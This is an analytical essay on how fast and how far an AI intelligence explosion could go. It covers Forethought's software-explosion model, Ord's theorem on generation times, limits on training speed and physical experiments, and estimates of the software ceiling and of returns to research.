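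Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to be real, writing that such infinities in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". Solomonoff thought that known technologies could make computing cheaper by several more orders of magnitude, and that expecting further gains was a matter of faith based on past performance. The essay's forecast needed only a hundredfold rise, which Solomonoff considered very likely within those 11 years.

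### When the ceiling slows growth early

In these examples, a ceiling has little effect until growth has almost reached it. A ceiling could instead make research harder from the start. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) assumes this in its model of an AI company that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's supply of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software.

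The model measures software by how useful it is to AI research. One doubling is any improvement worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers. By this measure, software has recently doubled about every three months. Full automation makes progress faster by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, which shortens the first doubling to about 11 days. The program then repeats these steps:

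1. Double the level of software.
2. Add the time this doubling took to the clock.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2 to the power p(1/r − 1).
4. Reduce r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers suddenly doubles. Its median is 0.3, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, and because half of progress depends on computing power for experiments, which does not increase. The third step makes each doubling shorter than the last when r is above 1 and longer when r is below 1. It corresponds to an exponent m of 1 + p(1 − 1/r) in the growth equation. The median r at the start is 1.2, which gives an m of only 1.05.

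Because r falls steadily from 1.2 to zero, it passes 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling. Forethought puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point in training efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a system of a given capability. These ranges come partly from data on past progress and partly from guesswork. In doublings of training efficiency, acceleration ends as follows:

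| Distance to the ceiling | Doublings to the ceiling | Doublings before acceleration ends | Rise by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 20 | about 3 | 10-fold |
| 11 orders of magnitude | 37 | about 6 | 70-fold |
| 16 orders of magnitude | 53 | about 9 | 460-fold |

The program itself runs on doublings of software, which come twice as often. Each doubling of training efficiency counts as about two doublings of software, because it also lets the company train more capable researchers. A ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away is therefore about 73 software doublings away, and each one reduces r by about 0.016. With the other median values, the run goes like this:

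| Software doubling | r | Days it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 |
| 2nd | 1.18 | 11.0 |
| 3rd | 1.17 | 10.7 |
| 4th | 1.15 | 10.4 |
| 13th | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| 25th | 0.81 | 11.5 |
| 37th | 0.61 | 32 |

The fastest doubling takes 9.0 days, so the feedback loop makes progress only about 27% faster than it was at the start. Most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. In the first year, software doubles about 33 times, which would have taken eight years at the recent pace. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computation, so this counts as about four years of overall AI progress. A constant eightfold pace would give the same result, so AI progress can be very fast without accelerating much.

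The height of the limit has a moderate effect on the speed of growth. The first year brings about three years of overall progress if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away and about five if it is 16 away, so a limit ten billion times higher increases the first year's progress by roughly 60%.

The assumption that r falls steadily has a larger effect. If r stayed at 1.2 until software hit an abrupt ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, software would complete all 73 doublings in about ten months. This would be about nine years of overall progress, more than twice what declining returns allow in a full year with the same ceiling and initial conditions. Progress slows down so early because r falls with every doubling, and a ceiling at that height does not by itself imply that r falls before software reaches it.

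Forethought acknowledges that this assumption could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might stay close to their initial value until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. They might also collapse much sooner, for example because most of the remaining improvements require huge experiments that the company lacks the chips to run.

To allow for uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing the value of each quantity from a range (0.4 to 3.6 for r). The table shows how often a given amount of overall AI progress happened within a short period in these runs.

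| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Ten years of progress in one year requires a ceiling more than 10 orders of magnitude away and returns that stay high until software gets close to it. This is easier if r starts higher. If it starts at 2.4, for instance, it stays above 1 for 58% of the way to the ceiling. Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one year would take either about 30 orders of magnitude of further efficiency gains or a fundamentally new way of developing AI.

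Two variants of the model gave broadly similar results. Adding the time needed to train each new system barely changed the results, partly because the AI systems could use some of their improvements to shorten training. When AI took over research gradually instead of all at once, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30%, although that version also used higher returns and a more distant ceiling.

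Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in its exact numbers. The percentages depend directly on the input ranges, and the range for the ceiling is the most speculative. Holding the number of chips fixed probably makes the forecast too low, since AI companies would keep adding chips. The forecast could be too high if easy discoveries are made before full automation.

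### Do limits rule out an explosion?

In 2008 Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later turned to brain research, argued that there would be no intelligence explosion because a self-improving computer would inevitably run into physical limits on how big and fast computers can be. He said AI would end up where it would have without self-improvement, and "we'd just get there a bit faster".

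The first part is reasonable, since two paths that lead to the same physical limit may well end at the same level. But we can't infer from the existence of the limit whether "a bit faster" means 10% or a thousandfold. Solomonoff's accelerating series starts with a two-year doubling, so it can be compared with a steady doubling every two years. If the limit is ten times the starting level, steady growth reaches it in 6.6 years and the accelerating series in 3.6, which is less than twice as fast. For a thousandfold limit, the times are 20 years and 4, and for a millionfold limit, 40 years and 4.

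Hawkins's conclusion is therefore plausible if the limit is low, because growth then has little room to accelerate. Loosemore gives a reason to doubt that the limit is that low. A machine with the brain's design but electronic signals could plausibly run 1,000 times faster. Signal delay could prevent this only if the brain happened to be close to the limits of both biological and electronic signalling, which would be a strange coincidence. At 1,000 times human speed, an AI could get from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day, if it did not have to wait for slow experiments.

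Toby Walsh's argument from limits is more careful. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) quotes Walsh's premise that "there are many fundamental limits within the universe". Walsh accepts that AI may surpass humans and doubts only that it will lead to runaway growth. His example of gains that halve with each generation belongs to his separate argument about diminishing returns.

AI can improve enormously despite limits and diminishing returns. If each generation's gain is half the previous one, the total gain approaches twice the first. A first gain of 10% therefore keeps the total improvement below 20%, but a first gain of 500 times the original level lets the system reach about 1,000 times that level. The rule also does not limit how quickly the generations follow one another. The example therefore shows that endless self-improvement need not lead to unlimited intelligence,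 but it does not rule out a large and rapid rise that levels off.

Yampolskiy replies that physical limits certainly exist but may be too distant to affect anything we would observe during an intelligence explosion. This is right about the hyperbolic curves above, which a distant limit barely changes. Yampolskiy also suggests, less convincingly, that the constants of physics might change over time and move the limits with them. Nobody has measured a change large enough to matter to a computer, and the point about distant limits does not depend on one.

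Some tasks also have ceilings that are easy to reach. Computer scientists have solved checkers, so extra intelligence can't improve on the best existing program. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case. But Yampolskiy points out that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve undecidable problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty.

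A finite limit rules out infinite growth in whatever quantity it limits, but another measure of the same system may still go to infinity. Ord gives the example of an AI system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. If its reliability reaches 100%, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but this only means that it has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. Anyone who says that growth must stop therefore has to specify which quantity will stop growing.

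Yampolskiy replies to the argument from diminishing returns that shrinking gains can still add up to an unlimited total. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows beyond any number. But growth without a limit can be far slower than growth towards one. This sum passes 10 only after 12,367 terms and 20 only after more than 270 million. If each term were one generation of AI and each generation took a day, reaching 10 would take 34 years and reaching 20 would take about 750,000 years.

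## How short can one cycle of improvement become?

The twentieth doubling in Solomonoff's series takes two minutes, and no company can train a new AI system that quickly. Ord argues in the August 2026 analysis that modellers have neglected the generation time, which is how long one cycle of improvement takes.

### Ord's theorem

Most equations for an intelligence explosion treat growth as continuous, as if every gain fed back into research the instant it happened. In practice someone has to finish a better system before it can help with research, so the level of AI rises in steps. Ord therefore describes each cycle by how long it takes and how much it adds to the level. The level reaches infinity in a finite time if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

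- The cycle times have a finite sum, even over infinitely many cycles.
- The gains add up without bound.

If the cycle times have no finite sum, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the level on that date is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, the level can never exceed the starting level plus that sum, however many cycles there are. But if the cycle times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many cycles finish before some date, and by then the level has passed every finite number.

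Even if cycle times shrink towards zero, infinitely many cycles can still take an infinite time. If the first cycle takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. If they take a year, a quarter of a year, a ninth of a year and so on, all of them together take about 1.64 years. Ord recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec had already noticed this. In Moravec's model, AI researchers complete infinitely many generations in a finite time if their computers' speed grows with the square of the number of generations, but not if it grows only in proportion to that number.

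Larger gains per cycle cannot make up for cycles that shrink too slowly. Ord imagines a system whose nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies its level, A, by 2ᴬ. Its level never reaches infinity, but if the nth cycle takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ years instead, the level reaches infinity in a finite time, even if that cycle adds only 1/n to it.

The system with the huge gains is still faster in practice, although it never reaches infinity. If both systems start at level 1, it passes 10⁶⁰⁰ after four cycles, which take 25 months. The other reaches infinity after about 101 years, but its level is still only about 517 after 100 years. If both faced a ceiling at 1,000, the system with the huge gains would reach it in 22 months, while the other would need more than a century. The theorem distinguishes finite growth from infinite growth, but a forecaster who expects a ceiling needs to know the actual cycle times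 and gains.

The theorem's result is the same for a quantity and for its logarithm, since one grows without bound whenever the other does. This is useful because researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the apparent shape of progress. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

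### What a minimum cycle time does

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth by any finite date, but growth can still be faster than exponential if each cycle brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Suppose every cycle takes three months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.3 million within 15 months. The continuous version of this process would reach infinity after three months.

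In this example the doubling time falls from three months to about eight days by the fifth cycle, although the generation time never changes. Ord therefore warns that a rapidly falling doubling time does not mean cycles are getting shorter.

If each cycle brings the same percentage gain, a minimum cycle time turns accelerating growth into exponential growth. Suppose doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, as in Solomonoff's series, but none can take less than a month. The first five take 46.5 months in total and the next 15 take a month each, so all 20 take 5.1 years instead of 4. The table gives the time for other minimums.

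| Shortest possible doubling | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 1 day | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1 month | 4.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 3 months | 5.3 | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 12.0 | 22.0 |

A minimum cycle length of one day hardly changes the time needed for 20 doublings, but a minimum of three months nearly doubles it. A long minimum also makes the height of the ceiling matter again. Raising the ceiling from a thousandfold to a millionfold delays the end of growth by 34 hours if there is no minimum, but by ten months if the minimum is one month.

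Ord thinks an explosion might go through these phases:

0. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the pace they set.
1. AI does more and more of the research. Cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. Cycles cannot get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
3. The level of AI approaches a ceiling, and growth slows until it stops.

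With a one-month minimum, the accelerating phase in the example covers only the first five doublings, a 32-fold rise. Ord finds this sequence plausible but does not derive it from anything known about AI. It depends on each cycle producing the same percentage gain, and on cycles reaching their minimum length before AI reaches its ceiling. An explosion can be dangerous even without an accelerating phase. As Ord points out, if AI merely made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

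### Fast and slow steps

The shortest possible cycle depends on which part of AI development the AI is improving. Davidson and colleagues note that each of the three feedback loops contains some steps that are much quicker than others.

| Loop | Main delay now | Quicker steps | Slower steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | Fine-tuning and other changes to a finished model | Algorithms designed for new hardware |
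| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | New designs for existing factories | New chip-printing machines, materials science |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | Final assembly of a factory | Building the machines that make its machines |

Davidson and colleagues do not expect the slowest step to determine the pace of improvement. They think AI will take over the quick steps first, and that the resulting progress will help shorten the slow ones. They also think that steps such as materials science account for only a small part of progress.

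The quick steps may stop producing improvements if the slow ones aren't repeated too. In seconds, an AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects it to tools and breaks up its tasks. But Ord doubts that a system could improve itself very far this way while the underlying model stayed the same.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes how 18 AI models worked without help on a contest to train a small language model faster. In 8.7 days the best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. It made about half of that progress in the first day. The contest shows that AI can run research cycles quickly when the experiments are small, but the work did not make Fable 5 a better researcher, so it did not complete a cycle of self-improvement.

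### How long training takes

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and learns from the results. A company can repeat the second stage without repeating the first. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted unseen text about equally well after pretraining, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. So a useful cycle does not have to take the three months needed to train a leading model from scratch.

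Epoch AI finds that training runs for leading language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than 8.6 months (90% range 6.1 to 14.2 months) are not worthwhile, and that the trend will reach 8.6 months around May 2027.

A company that must finish a training run by a certain date can often do better by starting later, with better algorithms and chips. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, which together make about 4.05-fold. A run lasting T years therefore provides effective compute in proportion to T/4.05ᵀ, which is largest when T is 1/ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). If AI made both kinds of progress ten times faster, the best length would fall to 26 days. Faster progress would then shorten the cycle by itself, because a long run would be out of date before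 it finished.

Companies could already train many models much faster by using more chips. In December, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, often far less, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips could do 10²⁶ FP8 operations in about eight days, even at only 20% of the chips' capacity.

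By contrast, *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that needed less than a thousandth as much computation but took 23 days to pretrain, because its developers had at most 512 older chips. A further training stage took seven days, and another, which taught the model to handle long texts, took 20 hours. The length of a run therefore depends heavily on how many chips a developer can afford.

Better software also shortens training runs. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the computation. On the same chips, a saving of that size would cut a 100-day run to two days.

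How often a company produces new models is a poor guide to its generation time. The chart Anthropic published in December 2026 includes unreleased models from August, September and November. If each took three months to train, the company must have started some before finishing others, and the later ones could not have benefited fully from the earlier ones. Ord recommends that AI companies report separate generation times for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

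### Steps that have to wait for one another

More chips and faster researchers shorten a cycle only up to a point, because some steps cannot begin until others have finished. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel computers in 1967. If a share p of a task becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

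Suppose a cycle takes 100 days: 60 for research and coding, 30 for training and 10 for tests with users. If AI does the research and coding a thousand times as fast, the cycle still takes 40 days. If training also becomes ten times as fast, the cycle takes 13 days, and the tests account for more than three quarters of it. The cycle cannot take less than 10 days unless the tests also become shorter.

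Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, applies similar reasoning to AI companies. If programmers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, then even infinitely fast coding can at most double their output.

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part stays the same. A company could shorten that part, at some risk of missing problems, by testing its systems for two days instead of ten or by replacing the users with simulated ones. It could also prepare many improvements while it waits, which would increase the gain from each cycle without shortening it.

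The law also applies inside a training run. Pretraining is a long series of updates, each of which must build on the last. In each update, the chips pass a batch of text through the network's layers in order, work back through them to calculate how to improve each stored number, and then change the numbers. Each layer needs the previous layer's output. Extra chips can divide up the arithmetic within a layer, but they still have to start each calculation and exchange the results.

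Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how much these delays restrict training. They estimated that multiplying two large tables of numbers takes at least nine microseconds, including communication. In their example, the network has 100 blocks with two multiplications each, and every update goes through them forwards and backwards. An update therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips there are. If each update uses about four million tokens of text, the largest possible training run in three months is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

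Chips become less efficient long before that. From about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, by their estimate, the chips spend a growing share of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Adding chips still helps at this stage, but each one adds less than the last.

The formulas Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used to calculate how large a three-month training run could be also show how short a run of a given size could be. Halving the time halves the number of updates, and so halves the amount of text the model can learn from. The best size for a model is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the model must be half as large too. Computation is proportional to the model's size times the amount of text, so it falls to a quarter. A one-day run can therefore use only about 1/8,300 as much computation as a three-month run.

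| Training time | Chips lose efficiency above | No run can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 1 week | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 day | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 hour | 4 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁴ |

On these assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could take as little as six or seven days without wasting much of the chips' capacity. Even if any amount of capacity could be wasted, it would take about five hours. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their limits on the size of a run could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. Since the largest possible run grows with the square of the time allowed, an error of two orders of magnitude would change these minimum times by a factor of ten.

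Developers may also find ways around the limits. Training with larger batches would take fewer updates, and networks with fewer but wider layers would need fewer steps per update. If useful batch sizes grow as quickly as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has found, a three-month training run could stay efficient up to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cutting the delays tenfold would raise the upper limit a hundredfold, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that is about as much as anything like present technology allows.

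Most of the nine-microsecond delay comes from the design of chips and networks, since light travels 2.7 kilometres in that time. If all the chips were within 30 metres of one another and the speed of light were the only source of delay, the updates in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about three minutes. But finishing that quickly would require more than 30 million Rubin chips running at full capacity and drawing over 70 gigawatts. Nobody could remove that much heat from so small a space, so heat would limit the speed of the run well before the speed of light did.

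Reinforcement learning has a different delay, because a system must finish a task before it can learn from the result. If each attempt takes ten hours and there must be 100 rounds in sequence, training takes at least 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Developers can overlap the rounds, but the system then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself. As AI systems take on longer tasks, this stage could get slower even while pretraining gets faster.

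### Waiting for the physical world

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The next day, Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring it had found with AI. In the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026), the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, which is 300 to 400 times as long as the agents needed.

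A computer can check a proof as fast as it can run the proof-checking program. In a trial of a lung drug, doctors have to wait months to see how treatment changes patients' lungs. More AI researchers might choose a better drug or design a smaller trial, but measuring the effects of a year of treatment would still take at least a year.

Most research on AI software is like the mathematics, because its experiments are computations. Chip research is partly like the drug trial. A silicon wafer typically takes around three months to go through the hundreds of steps in an advanced factory. To test whether chips will last for years, manufacturers commonly run them hot to speed up ageing, but this still takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

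AI can reduce the number of experiments more easily than it can shorten each one. If engineers need ten three-month rounds of experiments to perfect a manufacturing process, and each round depends on the last, they need two and a half years. An AI system that chose experiments well enough to need only three rounds would finish in nine months. It could finish in less than three months only by changing how factories make wafers or by predicting the results so well that it needed no test.

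### Could effective compute double in a day?

Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI progress could eventually become 100 times as fast as its recent pace, or faster. By their account, effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold rise takes three years. If it doubled every day, the same rise would take ten days, which is about 100 times as fast.

Davidson and colleagues ask whether each loop could plausibly run at that speed. In software, developers can implement and test some improvements to a finished model within a day. Epoch AI has estimated that selected improvements of this kind were equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. Once these run out, progress would depend on the time needed to train new models. Davidson and colleagues say the speed of the chip technology loop is hard to know, but they see no obvious reason why it should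 be slower than the other loops if factories could make chips in a day.

For chip production, Davidson and colleagues compare factories to fruit flies. At 29°C, a fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become about 202 in eight days, doubling roughly every 1.2 days. Each new fly has a brain, so the flies' total computing power doubles just as quickly. They acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can, and that more flexible hardware might take longer to make. But they think it would be surprising if evolution had found the fastest possible way to copy a computer.

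Fruit flies show that no law of nature prevents matter that contains a small computer from copying itself in about a day, but everything beyond that is a guess. Flies grow on food that other organisms have made, while a chip factory has to start from ores and sand. Nobody has designed a factory that could copy itself at all, and there may be no practical route from present factories to one that does so in days.

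The software part assumes that developers can find a new improvement worth a factor of two every day. They can certainly test some improvements in a day, but it is a guess that they can find them that often. A handful of past improvements worth 5- to 30-fold does not show that there are enough left to sustain a daily doubling. Davidson and colleagues call their figure a theoretical limit, but they do not derive it from thermodynamics, the speed of light or any other law that would make faster progress impossible.

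They also do not predict that progress will get that fast. Regulation could slow it, or AI could approach its ceiling before progress reaches top speed. They consider a leap from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computing power is limited and new models take about three months to train.

Even if daily doubling were possible, it could not last long, because it would use up ten orders of magnitude of headroom in 33 days. If a one-milligram fruit fly had unlimited food and doubled in mass every day, it would reach a fifth of the Earth's mass in 100 days.

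The comparison with the recent pace is also out of date, since it refers to growth up to early 2025. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predict unseen text from the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that this measure has improved about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. If growth in effective compute had sped up by the same factor, doubling every day would be only about 16 times the present pace. That conversion is uncertain because the measure covers one company and one kind of text, and leaves out reinforcement learning.

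## How far can software improve on fixed hardware?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on a standard test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the two models to illustrate software progress, which comes from better algorithms and data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* says such progress could be especially rapid because it doesn't require manufacturing anything first.

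Physical limits on hardware restrict how many operations a machine can perform, but not how much it learns from each one. Suppose a company trains a system with 10²⁸ FLOP, and its software later becomes 10¹⁶ times more efficient. The same chips could then achieve with 10²⁸ FLOP what would take 10⁴⁴ FLOP with today's methods. Performing 10⁴⁴ FLOP would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a second, even at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/J, the Landauer limit with 1,000 erasures per operation.

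Hardware affects software progress indirectly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. There is also a limit to how far software can improve on fixed hardware. As Forethought points out, no software will make a pocket calculator match a top human expert. No formula gives that limit, so Davidson and Houlden estimated how far away it is by starting from the human brain.

### Where the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude come from

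Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software can improve starting from the first AI that can do all of an AI company's research, which they assume takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train. By the time a person has grown up and become an expert, their brain has performed around 10²⁴ FLOP. This is Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second multiplied by the billion seconds in 30 years. People therefore learn about four orders of magnitude more efficiently than the AI would. Because both numbers are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden widen the gap to between two and six orders of magnitude.

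That range is narrow given how uncertain its inputs are. Carlsmith's estimates for the brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which gives a gap of two to six orders of magnitude even if the AI's 10²⁸ FLOP is exactly right. That figure now looks high, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and AI was already doing a good deal of the company's research. If 10²⁶ is enough for full automation, AI will by then have closed two more orders of magnitude of the gap, and the whole range falls to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude.

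Davidson and Houlden then list ways in which software could learn more efficiently than a brain:

| Assumed gain over the brain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | 10 to 100,000 | A scaling law measured on language models |
| More of the data is relevant | 3 to 10 | A rough count of hours spent studying |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 | Judgement |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | Known constraints, guessed effect |
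| Combining the best human abilities | 3 to 10 | Known differences between people, guessed effect |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | Judgement |
| Better coordination between AI systems | 3 to 10 | Judgement |

The largest entry has the most evidence. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a language model makes the best use of its training computation if it learns from about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. A brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses. Davidson and Houlden count its data as one piece per second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ pieces. At 20 pieces per synapse, a brain would need 2 × 10¹⁵, which would take more than 60 million years to collect. By this standard, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it receives. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that, if DeepMind's results held for brains, a better balance of size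 and data would give the same performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

It is doubtful that the law holds for brains. Taken literally, DeepMind's formula implies that a network with a few hundred million synapses, about 400,000 times fewer than a person has, could match a human brain if it had about 250 years of experience. The law also comes from networks that learn from text, and one piece of data per second is an arbitrary way to count what a child sees and hears. Davidson and Houlden accept that the best balance for a brain might be completely different, which is why this entry starts as low as 10.

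The entry for relevant data comes from a simpler calculation. Someone who becomes an expert in machine learning studies it for at most eight hours a day. If nothing they do in the other hours helps with the job, using only relevant data gives a factor of three, but learning to talk and reason presumably does help.

The brain's physical constraints are well established, but the size of their effect is a guess. Signals cross the brain slowly, each synapse adjusts using only nearby information, and the brain cannot reuse one stored value in many places as AI systems do. But chips also have constraints, such as slow access to memory. Evolution could also shape the brain's hardware and its learning algorithm together, while AI on fixed hardware has to use existing chips.

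The remaining entries have less support. People differ widely in ability, and Davidson and Houlden imagine combining all the favourable mutations in one mind. Evolution doesn't always find the best design, and the human genome can encode only about 10⁹ bits, so AI systems could write far more complicated learning algorithms. Copies of an AI could also exchange their internal states directly, whereas people have to use language. These are reasons to expect some gain, but we can't tell from them whether it would be threefold or thirtyfold.

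Multiplying the low ends gives about 7,000, or four orders of magnitude. Multiplying the high ends gives about 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 orders of magnitude was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they cut the upper figure to 10. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude between AI and people gives the final range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Some double counting is easy to find. The entries for better lessons and more relevant lessons overlap, because a carefully chosen set of lessons is both better and more relevant than what a person normally learns from. The entries for combining human abilities and for a better learning algorithm also overlap, since some people may be cleverer because their brains learn in a better way.

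Another reason for doubt, according to Davidson and Houlden, is that nobody has seen gains this large. The training computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and they don't know of a much larger gain. They call the distance to the ceiling a "massive remaining uncertainty".

Past gains may also be the wrong kind for this estimate, which concerns how much more capable a system could become with the same training computation. Much of the measured progress consists of reaching an existing level of capability with less computation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training computation. But someone had to train BERT first, and imitating it could not produce a model better than any that already existed.

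So each end of the range depends on several guesses all being right, modest ones for the lower end and bold ones for the upper. The true figure could plausibly be 3 or 20, and no current measurement could rule out either.

### How returns to research were estimated

The ceiling matters less for the first year or two than the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Unlike the ceiling, r has left a trace in past data. Epoch AI studied image-recognition programs and found that each doubling of the number of researchers brought about 1.4 doublings in training efficiency. Forethought started from that figure and adjusted it five times:

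| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Easy discoveries run out before AI takes over research | 1.2 |

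Forethought's model measures software by its usefulness to research, so the first adjustment converts training efficiency into that measure. Forethought settled on 2 doublings of software for each doubling of efficiency, based on estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

The fifth row of the table compares two ways of measuring progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI, which tracked the computation needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found that doubling took 16 months. Forethought attributes the difference to easy discoveries that became available each time researchers got bigger machines. Fixed hardware would allow no more of these, so Forethought multiplied r by 9/16. For the last row, it assumed that software would advance by about three of the ten remaining orders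 of magnitude before 2030, and that r would fall by a tenth of its value for each order of magnitude.

The upward adjustments multiply r by about three and the downward ones divide it by slightly more, so the final estimate is close to the initial one. But it is sensitive to individual adjustments. Without the first, the estimate would be 0.6, which implies that progress would slow down from the start. Without the factor of 9/16, it would be 2.1. Forethought allows for this with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either way. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r is above 1 is about 60%.

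Forethought separately counts only how many copies of an AI the same chips can run, to avoid estimating how much a more capable researcher is worth. This gives a value between 1 and 2, which still makes acceleration fairly likely.

### Did research produce the gains?

All these figures depend on measurements of software progress, which are poor. Epoch AI collected estimates of how quickly the training computation needed for a given level of capability falls. Including margins of error, they range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Some estimates of r for language models used an older figure of threefold a year. Since r is the growth of software divided by the growth of research effort, replacing threefold with tenfold would roughly double those estimates.

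Epoch AI also describes an effect that could make estimates of r much too high. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared modern Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older type. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extended to 10²³ FLOP, the trend gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that came from the switch to Transformers and the better balance of model size and training data that DeepMind described in 2022.

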